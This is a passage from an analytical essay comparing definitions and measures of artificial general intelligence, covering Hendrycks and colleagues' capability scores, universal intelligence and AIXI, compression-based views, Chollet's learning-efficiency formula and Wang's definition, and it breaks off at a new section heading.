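| Domain | An example of what the system must do | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get top marks in American school exams in physics and chemistry | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document several pages long | 6 | 10 |
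| Mathematics | Solve over 90% of a set of competition algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film up to three hours long | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a short story after 48 hours' worth of other experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
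| Visual processing | Find a path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech from a noisy recording | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Close browser tabs one by one with a virtual mouse | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain is divided into smaller tests, many with a pass mark. The pattern puzzles, worth four of the ten reasoning points, come from two private sets, each presented in both pictures and words. In each format, a system earns one point for beating half of the human comparison group or two for reaching the 90th percentile. In another reasoning test, the system must sort cards by a rule that changes without warning and make fewer than 15 errors in total. A system earns the two points for visual reasoning only if it is proficient at every listed skill, from rotating shapes mentally to reading clocks. In the speed tests, the system has to match an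 average well-educated adult, and the time it spends "thinking" counts.

GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 were uneven. It got full marks in mathematics and rose from zero to seven points in reasoning, but it did no better at storing or retrieving memories. Four of the retrieval points are for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements), and both models scored zero on this. A system earns those points if it hallucinates on fewer than 5% of a set of factual questions without looking anything up. A model that cut its rate from 40% to 6% would gain nothing, but cutting it further to 4% would earn all four points.

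These scores are now old. The project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still headlined 27% and 57% in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still took its data from the same scores. Someone would have to run the tests again to get an up-to-date total. Hendrycks and colleagues say that anyone may do so, because they specify tasks and let testers use the best tests available at the time. Specifying tasks keeps the definition from going out of date with any one dataset, but it makes a single total less definite. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders could give different totals, since two honest graders might disagree about whether a synthetic voice sounds natural.

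A well-educated adult might not score 100%. By definition, nine in ten people fall below the 90th percentile of their comparison group, and about half of well-educated adults will be slower than average on any given speed test. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the tests, not anyone with a college degree. GPT-5's 57% therefore does not mean that it was 57% as capable as an ordinary graduate. The totals would be easier to interpret alongside the scores of actual graduates.

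### Arbitrary weights and familiar questions

The effect of weighting domains equally depends on how finely the theory divides the mind. Older versions of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treated the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same and averaged the two scores, GPT-5 would have had 55 points out of 90, or 61%. The weights within domains are also debatable. Planning is worth one point, the same as drawing many different designs by joining dots, though an employer would surely care more about planning.

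Larger changes in the weights affect the score more. GPT-5 averaged about 97% on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but 40% on the other seven domains. It would score about 68% if the first three domains made up half the total, and about 46% if they made up a tenth. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable. They chose equal weights to avoid assuming that any ability matters most, because reasoning ability predicts people's results on other tests but may not predict machines' results. The weights don't change what a system must do to reach 100%, which is to get full marks in every domain. They do change how far from 100% a system appears to be, and so how useful the score is as the measure of progress that Roitblat found missing.

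A test stops measuring progress once a system has full marks on it. GPT-5 already had all ten points in mathematics, so GPT-6 Astra could not raise the total by scoring 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems that AGI Society lists among its results. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this, because they want to know whether a machine has the abilities of a well-educated person, not how far it exceeds that person in one field.

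Leaked questions are a worse problem because they can make a weak system look strong. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies sometimes train models on material very similar to the tests, and they advise evaluators to rephrase questions or use new ones. That may not be enough for some of their own examples. One question in the film test is who took credit for levitating a character in *Wicked*, which a model could answer from a plot summary without watching the film. Testers could check whether the score falls when they ask the same questions without showing the film.

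The paper acknowledges some limits: its examples are in English, some of its cultural questions are about the United States, and it leaves out physical skills, so a machine could score 100% and fail the coffee test. The choice of human abilities raises a deeper difficulty. Short tests of this kind work on people partly because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Somebody who can hold a list of numbers in mind and reverse it can probably also follow a complicated set of instructions, so a psychologist can learn a lot from that one test. A programmer can make a computer reverse a list with one line of code, and that tells us nothing about what else the computer can do. Machines therefore need broader and more varied tests of each ability than people do.

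### When nine perfect scores are not enough

A single total can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a system scores 100% in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage. The arithmetic mean, which Hendrycks and colleagues use, adds up the ten scores and divides by ten:

(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90%

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

(100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0%

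With a pass mark of 80%, this system would be an AGI by the first method and would score zero by the second. Hendrycks and colleagues require 100% for AGI, so by their rule the system fails either way. But its developer might think the work nearly finished from the first score and barely begun from the second. Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example, warning that a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

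Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean is the wrong way to measure generality because it lets strength in one area make up for total failure in another. Fourati uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the scores in the n domains. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean when p is −1. Low scores reduce the result more as p falls, and as p falls without limit the result approaches the system's lowest score. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 gets 24% on this measure and GPT-4 gets 7%, although their arithmetic means are 58% and 27% in the figures Fourati uses. The current version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper gives GPT-5 an arithmetic mean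 of 57%.

Fourati is right that some weaknesses limit everything else. An assistant that forgets each day's instructions overnight cannot manage a project for a month, however well it reasons. But averages that give extra weight to low scores can be extremely sensitive near zero. If the system with nine perfect scores improved from 0% to 1% in memory storage, its arithmetic mean would rise from 90% to 90.1%, while its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 63%. Few people would think that such a small improvement had taken the system most of the way to general intelligence. Hadamard's third condition rules out this kind of instability.

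Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks, because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. GPT-5's geometric mean is then 16%. A floor of 1% would make it about 39%, so the result depends heavily on a technical choice unrelated to what GPT-5 can do. Fourati also points out that the 24% is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model got about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common scale, and the scores would not have been close if the puzzles had been harder or easier.

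A profoundly deaf mathematician might score close to zero on auditory processing, and a strict average such as the geometric mean would then give a low total to someone whose general intelligence nobody doubts. Whether a zero should disqualify a person or machine depends on which ability is missing and whether they can manage without it. A definition could therefore set a minimum for each essential ability and ignore the others. The 100% requirement already works like a set of minimums, but it makes musical judgement as essential as memory.

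### Skill that training data can buy

François Chollet argues that skill is not the same as intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. Someone who cares about the effects of AI can reply that a system with a clerk's skills puts the clerk out of a job however it acquired them. This reply is good for tasks that testers have actually tried, but less convincing for untested ones. Like coaching for the SAT, training a model on thousands of card-sorting games might raise its score for adapting to new rules without making it any better at adapting to a new manager.

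Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem by including some tests of learning. The memory tests require a system to learn new facts, procedures and preferences and use them days later without external tools, in a new session so that it can't reread the earlier conversation. They describe relying on long context windows, which let a model process a lot of text at once, as a "contortion" that makes up for the lack of real long-term memory, and say the same about looking facts up with a search tool.

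These restrictions fit awkwardly with a definition based on what a system can do. Suppose the harness, the software around a model during a test, lets it save notes and consult them in the next session. The model may get most of the ten points for memory storage if the notes are allowed, and none if the rule against external tools covers them. People keep diaries too, and someone who only wants to know whether an assistant will remember last week's instructions has no reason to forbid the notes. Hendrycks and colleagues' practical objection to relying on long contexts is that they require a lot of computation and fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. Testers could check whether notes also fail on such work by extending the memory test from two days to two months.

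## Universal intelligence: performance across all computable environments

Capability-based definitions require someone to choose the tasks and weight them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid that choice. They condensed well-known expert definitions into one, that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that chooses actions, whether a person, an animal or a program. They then replaced "a wide range" with every environment that a computer program could produce, and took the weights from the theory of computation.

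### Measuring simplicity in bits

The weights come from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Many rules fit any finite set of observations, such as the numbers 1, 2, 4, so a learner needs a prior to choose among them. Solomonoff's prior favours simpler rules, a preference known as Occam's razor. He made "simpler" precise by treating each rule as a computer program and measuring its length in bits.

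Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have produced the data so far. In the notation of *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025), a string x has the probability

P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum covers all programs p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, just as each extra coin toss halves the chance of getting a particular sequence of heads and tails. The probability that the next symbol is a, after x, is then P(xa) / P(x).

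Suppose x is 010101 and only two programs produce strings that begin this way. A 10-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 15-bit program prints 010101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 32/33, or about 97%. If the next symbol is 1 instead, it rules out the 10-bit program and leaves all the weight on the 15-bit one. If a deterministic program generates a sequence, the total number of wrong predictions Solomonoff induction makes is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program.

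The length of that shortest program is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, K. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long random string has high complexity, because usually no program much shorter than the string can print it.

K depends on the reference machine, the computer that runs the programs, since a program can be short in one language and long in another. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. If a translator of 300 bits lets a second machine run the first machine's programs, no string's complexity is more than 300 bits higher on the second machine than on the first. That difference is negligible for a file whose complexity is a billion bits.

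### Legg and Hutter's formula

In Legg and Hutter's setting, the agent and its environment take turns. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. A cleverer player keeps count and changes the guess if the coins seem biased. Legg and Hutter think almost any problem can be framed this way if the rewards are set up suitably.

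The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its score.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe, provided that their rewards never add up to more than 1. The environments may involve chance, as the coin game does.
- μ is one of those environments, and K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, so 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight.
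- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ.

The limit on rewards prevents any environment from contributing an infinite amount. It also means Legg and Hutter don't have to decide how much a reward tomorrow is worth compared with one today, because that is determined by how each environment spreads its rewards over time. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to the measure, because the theorem treats all problems as equally likely and the measure weights environments unequally.

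Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score lower than a crude program that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. That program would play chess badly but would learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

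An environment's weight depends on its complexity, which is different from its difficulty. An elaborate world that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but very easy. Legg and Hutter weight by complexity because they want to favour agents that expect the world to be simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their idea of judging agents by decisions made in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

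The formula does not account for how much computing power an agent uses. Legg and Hutter say that a rat with human problem-solving ability would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. They also accept that an agent answering from an impossibly large table of stored replies would score as highly as one that worked the answers out. The amount of experience an agent needs affects its score somewhat, because a slow learner misses rewards while it is learning. But the formula does not penalize knowledge built in by the agent's designer.

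### AIXI, the highest scorer

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the maximum score, and called it AIXI. It combines Solomonoff induction with planning. AIXI begins by giving every computable environment a weight, which is larger for simpler environments. After each observation it raises the weights of environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the others. It then chooses the action that leads to the highest expected reward, looking ahead over everything that might follow. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI compactly as the best policy in a mixture of environments:

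ξ = Σ w(ν) × ν

Here ν is a candidate environment, w(ν) is its starting weight, and ξ is the weighted average of all the candidates. With Legg and Hutter's weights, an agent's expected reward in ξ is its universal intelligence, so AIXI gets the top score almost by construction.

Suppose AIXI can press one of two buttons, and two environments still fit everything it has seen. In both, the left button pays 5 cents. The right button pays nothing in the simpler environment, which has a weight of 32/33, and 10 cents in the other, which has a weight of 1/33. If only one press remains, AIXI presses left, because the right button is worth only 10/33 of a cent on average. If a thousand presses remain, it tries the right button first. That will probably cost 5 cents, but it has a 1 in 33 chance of revealing that the right button pays 5 cents more on each of the other 999 presses, or about $50 in total.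 AIXI therefore explores when doing so raises its expected total reward, without any instruction to be curious.

AIXI gets the best average result across environments, but a less intelligent agent can do better in some of them. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and hands over each one if the player answers "yes". Any intelligent player has learned to answer "yes" by the thirteenth note, but the thirteenth "yes" gets the player shot. A player who missed the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter would still call "yes" the intelligent answer, since the player had no reason to expect to be shot.

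### How another machine can reverse the ranking

Although the sum includes every computable environment, somebody still has to choose the reference machine, which affects the length of each environment's shortest program. For example, if there were only three environments, their shortest programs might be 1, 2 and 3 bits long on one machine and 3, 2 and 1 bits long on another.

| Environment | Weight on the first machine | Weight on the second machine | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
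|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 (1 bit) | 0.125 (3 bits) | 1 | 0.4 |
| Y | 0.25 (2 bits) | 0.25 (2 bits) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Z | 0.125 (3 bits) | 0.5 (1 bit) | 0.2 | 0.9 |

On the first machine, A scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.575, and B scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.5375, so A is more intelligent. On the second machine, A scores 0.125 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.275, and B scores 0.125 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.725. B is now far more intelligent, although neither agent's behavior has changed.

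The invariance theorem doesn't prevent this. No program's length changed by more than two bits, but two bits change a weight by a factor of four. A 100-bit translator would allow a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The theorem is reassuring for large files, where 100 bits are a tiny fraction of the length, but the measure gives most of its weight to tiny programs. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that the 16 or so simplest environments carry about 95% of the weight. The score therefore depends mostly on the simplest environments, where the choice of machine matters most.

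Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI, the most intelligent agent under Legg and Hutter's measure. A bad choice of machine can make AIXI perform badly.

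Their main construction is called a dogmatic prior. In the two-button example, the reference machine could have a very short program for an environment in which pressing the right button even once stops all rewards forever. AIXI would then start out almost certain that the right button is disastrous. As long as it presses left, the disastrous environment gives exactly the same rewards as the harmless ones, so AIXI never sees evidence against its belief. It keeps pressing left, even if the right button would have given twice the reward. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, some reference machine will make AIXI stick to that policy in this way, unless the policy's expected rewards fall close to zero.

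Solomonoff induction avoids this problem because a pure predictor observes the next symbol whatever it predicted, so the evidence gradually outweighs a bad prior. An agent observes only the results of its own actions, so AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes but may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

Universal intelligence scores can therefore change drastically with the choice of machine. An AIXI built with one machine's weights can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when another machine supplies the weights for the test. A tester can also rig the test against any particular AIXI by putting nearly all the weight on an environment that gives no reward, forever, after that AIXI's first action and the full reward after any other. The AIXI then scores almost 0, while every agent that starts with a different action scores almost 1.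 A similar choice of weights can bring an agent that does nothing arbitrarily close to the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine.

### Can a better choice of machine save the measure?

Defenders can reply that nobody would choose such perverse machines. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that bad reference machines exist but expect a fairly simple and natural one to give sensible results. However, "natural" is hard to define. Markus Müller tried to identify the simplest machines by how easily they simulate one another, but proved that his procedure has no stable answer. Another idea is to require short translators between the chosen machine and some standard one, but this requires choosing the standard. Short translators also offer limited protection.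 In Leike and Hutter's construction, a dogmatic machine that holds AIXI to its policy unless expected rewards fall below one thousandth needs only about 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. Translating the other way takes more bits, but fewer for a simple dogma such as "do nothing" than for a complicated one.

Legg and Veness also suggest choosing a machine that resembles the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. Each environment's weight would then be closer to how often an agent would encounter it in the real world. This is a sensible way to make the score useful, but it amounts to choosing a task distribution, and designers could disagree about what the world contains.

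Another reply is to let agents practise on sample environments before the test. Legg and Veness argue that a very powerful agent such as AIXI would then score highly whatever the machine. This probably overcomes many bad priors, since agents would learn from practice which threats are empty, but the test must then specify how much practice they get. Leike and Hutter discuss forcing the agent to explore more than AIXI would choose to. This does make one variant approach the best possible rewards on average, regardless of the machine, but the variant has to try actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap that no policy can escape, since every policy is equally good there.

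Some recent work accepts that the prior has to be relative to something. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes this as the established view among Bayesians, who hold that assumptions can support predictions but that no prior is universal. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes the prior relative to an "information vantage point", meaning a universal computer plus a source of information it can consult. From that vantage point, a rival can predict better than Solomonoff induction only to the extent that information about the data was already built into it. This is a good defence of Solomonoff induction as a way of predicting, but not of AIXI, which in the two-button case predicts its own rewards perfectly and still never finds the better button.

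Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), who include Legg and Hutter, now say in *From AGI to ASI* that the choice of machine may matter in practice, though theorists often treat it as irrelevant in the limit. They suggest gathering as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a predictor on it, so that the data largely fill the role of the prior. That seems a reasonable way to build a good agent, but as a definition of intelligence it has the same problem as the realistic reference machine, because somebody has to decide which sources are interesting.

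Universal intelligence is best understood as a family of measures, one for each reference machine. Once the machine is fixed, every agent has exactly one score, which is not true under most definitions of AGI.

### Turning the definition into a test

Even with the machine fixed, nobody can calculate the score. To show that a program is the shortest one for an environment, you would have to check that every shorter program fails to produce it. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which ones do. AIXI has the same problem, and Legg and Hutter note that its planning would take far too much computation to be practical even if we knew the complexity of every environment.

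AIXI also cannot represent a world that contains itself or another AIXI, because such a world is incomputable and so falls outside its set of candidate environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of the world they reason about. This extension does not make the score easier to calculate.

Legg and Hutter argue that a definition can be good without being practical. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern of any kind, but they can test only for particular patterns. If they defined randomness by a fixed list of tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. This is a fair point about definitions, but researchers pursuing a goal also need some way to tell whether a system is getting closer to it.

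Legg and Veness devised a practical approximation of universal intelligence called the algorithmic intelligence quotient, or AIQ. They avoided calculating complexity by generating programs at random, one bit at a time. Each additional bit halves the probability of producing a particular program, so short programs appear more often and need no separate weighting. Their reference machine was BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols. They discarded programs that ran too long and ran each remaining program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

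The researchers tested five learning agents. The simplest, Freq, only tracks the average reward for each action. The others were several versions of a standard method called Q-learning and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents finished in the expected order, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model of the world took longer to learn. Its score rose consistently when it had more time to plan. The ranking therefore depended partly on how long the agents had to learn, which each environment determines in the original formula.

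Legg and Veness then changed details of the machine, such as the number of symbols and the order in which it reported observations and rewards, and got much the same results. The ranking of the agents held, which is mildly reassuring, but they tested only a few simple agents on variants of one simple machine, BF, and they say that other machines need testing. When they looked at some of the environments, they found those with fewer than five symbols dull and many with around 30 incomprehensible, which makes it hard to judge what a high AIQ would mean outside the test.

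Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that could measure people, animals and machines on one scale. They argued that random sampling would repeatedly select the same trivial environments, and that in many of these the agent's actions would not affect its reward. They therefore required environments in which the agent can always affect its reward and random behaviour receives an average reward of zero. They called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any time and still have an estimate of the agent's intelligence.

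The test begins with the simplest environments and a time limit of one microsecond for each. After each environment, the test changes the complexity level in proportion to the average reward, which runs from −1 to 1. An agent that earns 1 at level 4 moves up to level 6, and one that earns −0.5 at level 4 moves down to level 3. The time limit grows by half each round regardless of reward, so after about 34 rounds it reaches one second, when a person can begin to respond. No environment appears twice, and the final score is the average reward over all the environments used.

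Hernández-Orallo and Dowe described only the results they expected, but their colleagues built a simplified prototype. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (Insa Cabrera, 2011) compared people with a Q-learning program to see whether the gap in scores matched the gap in intelligence. Legg and Veness report that the people did no better than Q-learning, a basic algorithm, so the two gaps did not match. They suspect that the environments, which had at most nine states and followed simple random patterns, suited algorithms better than people.

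A test that cannot distinguish a person from a small Q-learning program misses most of what people want AGI to do, so these results are weak evidence that people are less generally intelligent than they think. The anYnt researchers, who ran the experiments, seem to have reached a similar view of the test, since they also proposed a more realistic distribution of environments. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether people might score below some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in handling information from the human senses.

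### Is compression intelligence?

Testing an agent requires an environment for it to act in, but prediction alone is much easier to test because any file can be used. A good predictor can also compress a file by giving shorter codes to symbols it assigns higher probability. An ideal code for a symbol with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a symbol with probability one half takes 1 bit and one with probability one sixteenth takes 4. Kolmogorov complexity is the limit of this process, the size of the smallest program that outputs the file.

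Matthew Mahoney proposed in 1999 that text compression could replace Turing's imitation game. A program that could compress dialogue extremely well would have to predict which replies were likely at each point, and so could also hold a conversation. According to Legg and Hutter's 2007 survey, the best programs of the time needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, and people, who can use their knowledge of the world, needed about 1. If each character normally takes 8 bits, 100 megabytes of text would shrink to about 19 megabytes at the programs' rate and 12.5 at the human rate.

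The Hutter Prize, launched in 2006, turned this idea into a contest to compress a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia. It was meant to reward programs that captured knowledge of the world as well as English. Legg and Hutter themselves mentioned the main objections in 2007. It was unclear whether a powerful compressor would easily become a general AI, and a young child knows a lot about how to deal with the world that would be little use for compressing an encyclopedia.

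Language models have since made the link between prediction and compression much more familiar. Training them reduces the average number of bits (up to a choice of units) needed to encode the text they are learning to predict. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) showed experimentally that such models work as general-purpose compressors. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reported a nearly linear relationship between how well models compress text and how well they score on benchmarks. This is good evidence that the ability to compress text correlates with many of the skills people test for, at least among language models. It is weaker evidence that compression is intelligence, since models that have learned more from text would probably be better both at predicting more text and at answering questions about what it contains.

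Genewein and colleagues give a theoretical reason to take the connection seriously. They argue that training a large model to predict a huge and varied body of data approximates universal compression with limited resources, and that the approximation improves with scale. Other results suggest that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does. On this view, developers who add planning and search to a language model are roughly following AIXI's design. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, however, that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive, and say that current models still have trouble learning continually, planning reliably and working with very long contexts.

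How well a trained model compresses new text also doesn't show how much text it was trained on, just as an SAT score doesn't show how much a student practiced. To compare how efficiently two models learned, testers would have to count the bits needed to encode the text from the start of training, when the models still predict badly.

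## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Neither compression scores nor universal intelligence fully accounts for what a system was given beforehand. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that this omission is serious because a developer can reach any level of skill at a known task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence.

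### Buying skill

A programmer can give a program skill at an IQ puzzle by working out the method and coding it. The program will solve the puzzle, but the only intelligence involved was the programmer's. Data can also give a program skill. Chollet imagines a program that stores video game situations, each paired with a good action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the action. With enough stored situations, it could play any game for which developers can generate unlimited training data, but it would still be useless in a situation unlike those in storage.

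OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, is a real example. It beat top human players after training on 45,000 years of play, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Chollet thinks people overrate such systems because skill is good evidence of intelligence in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using abilities that would also help with many other things. A chess program may have no such abilities. He concludes that a task can demonstrate intelligence only if it involves learning a broad range of new tasks. These tasks must be new to the developers as well as to the machine, since a developer who knows the test can solve it and pass on the solution. In a talk covered in The Decoder's *François Chollet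 on the end of scaling*, he compared skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

### The formula

In Chollet's setup, an intelligent system practises a task and then produces a "skill program", a frozen player that takes the test alone. Skill belongs to the program, and intelligence belongs to the system that produced it. The system's intelligence is

I = Avg [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

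where the average is over all tasks in a chosen scope. The parts are:

- The scope is the set of tasks that count, and ω is the value that the evaluator places on solving each one.
- θ is the skill threshold, the level at which a program counts as having solved the task.
- C is a curriculum, meaning everything that passes between the task and the system during training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only curricula that bring the system up to the threshold, so a system that gets there half the time gets about half the credit.
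- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- E stands for experience, the relevant information in the training data that is still new to the system when it arrives.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the system must find beyond what its priors and the simplest answer to the training problems provide.

Chollet defines the last three using Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the threshold on the test, and R the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. K(S) is the length of S, and K(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it can consult x for free. Then

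P = [K(S) − K(S | initial system)] / K(S)

E = Σ [K(S | current system) − K(S | current system, new data)] / K(S), summed over the steps of training

GD = K(S | R, initial system) / K(S)

Irrelevant knowledge barely lowers a system's measured intelligence, because P includes only knowledge that helps to produce S. Noise in the training data doesn't count as experience, and repeated information counts only if the system failed to absorb it when it first appeared.

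Generalisation difficulty is higher the more the simplest solution to the training data has to change to pass the test. Chollet gives the example of labelling points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if the number is above zero", but it fails in the test, where −0.1 is true. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. The short rule leaves out the points' exact positions, which weren't needed to fit the training data but would have helped in the test.

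### A fast learner and a slow one

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 900 bits long and two systems each start with 300 of those bits, so P is 1/3 for both. Both train on the same ten lessons, repeated ten times, and each lesson contains a different 60 of the 600 missing bits. The fast system learns each lesson completely the first time. It receives 600 relevant new bits in the first round and none afterwards, so its E is 600/900, or 2/3.

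The slow system absorbs only 6 bits each time it sees a lesson. Each lesson therefore offers it 60 new bits in the first round, 54 in the next, and so on down to 6 in the tenth. That comes to 330 bits per lesson and 3,300 in total, so its E is 3,300/900, or 11/3. Both systems end up with the same program and so with the same skill. If GD is 0.4, ω × θ is 1, and both systems always reach the threshold, their scores are

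Fast system: 0.4 / (1/3 + 2/3) = 0.4

Slow system: 0.4 / (1/3 + 11/3) = 0.1

The fast system is four times as intelligent on this task, although the two finished programs would perform equally well on any test. If a developer had typed the whole solution into another system, that system would start with all 900 bits and have nothing left to learn, so its GD and its score would both be zero. They would also be zero if a developer trained a system on data covering every situation in the test, because the simplest program that solves the training situations would then solve the test too.

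The formula does not include computing power, so a system that tried billions of programs before settling on one would not score lower for it. Chollet suggests that people who care about computation, time, energy or risk could add terms for them.

### ARC Prize's definition

To compare two systems in practice, Chollet recommends choosing tasks that both can learn, fixing a level of skill, making sure both start with similar knowledge, and seeing which needs less experience to reach that level. He designed the ARC puzzles partly with this method in mind. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language or schooling and assume only what some developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which includes the ideas that objects persist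 and that some things pursue goals, as well as the ability to count small numbers and tell inside from outside.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the newer versions of the test, has changed how it words the goal. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* describes AGI as a system that can "match the learning efficiency of humans". In March 2025, ARC Prize said that AGI would exist once nobody could find a task that was easy for people and hard for AI. This version omits efficiency and depends on how good people are at inventing such tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

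This wording is much closer to a well-posed goal, because it states a scope and a pass mark. It still doesn't specify which human to compare the system with or which resource the system should use efficiently. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, measures efficiency by counting actions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls this the series' first formal measure of learning efficiency. In one harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The count doesn't account for what a player learned before the game began.

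### Wang and adaptation under pressure

An older definition also makes learning central but assumes a different kind of scarcity. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Wang wanted a definition that stays close to ordinary usage, draws a sharp boundary, leads to fruitful research and is as simple as possible.

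*Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains what Wang means by "insufficient". The system has limited memory and processing time, must respond in real time, and must be open to tasks whose content nobody specified in advance. To adapt, it uses past experience to predict what will happen and divides its limited resources among unlimited demands. A nurse who must decide which of six patients to see first, without time to examine any of them properly, shows intelligence in this sense.

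Under Chollet's formula, the nurse could think for a year, as long as no new information arrived. For Wang, the decision is intelligent partly because time is short. AIXI relies on unlimited computation, so it seems not to meet Wang's definition at all.

The nurse may also choose the wrong patient. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that adaptation in Wang's sense means making the best use of what one has, and doesn't guarantee success. This is fair to the nurse, but the definition is hard to use as a research goal because it sets no level that a system has to reach. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, partly because that is closer to how people talk about animals and human experts. Chollet's threshold θ already gives success this larger role.

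### Bennett's artificial scientist

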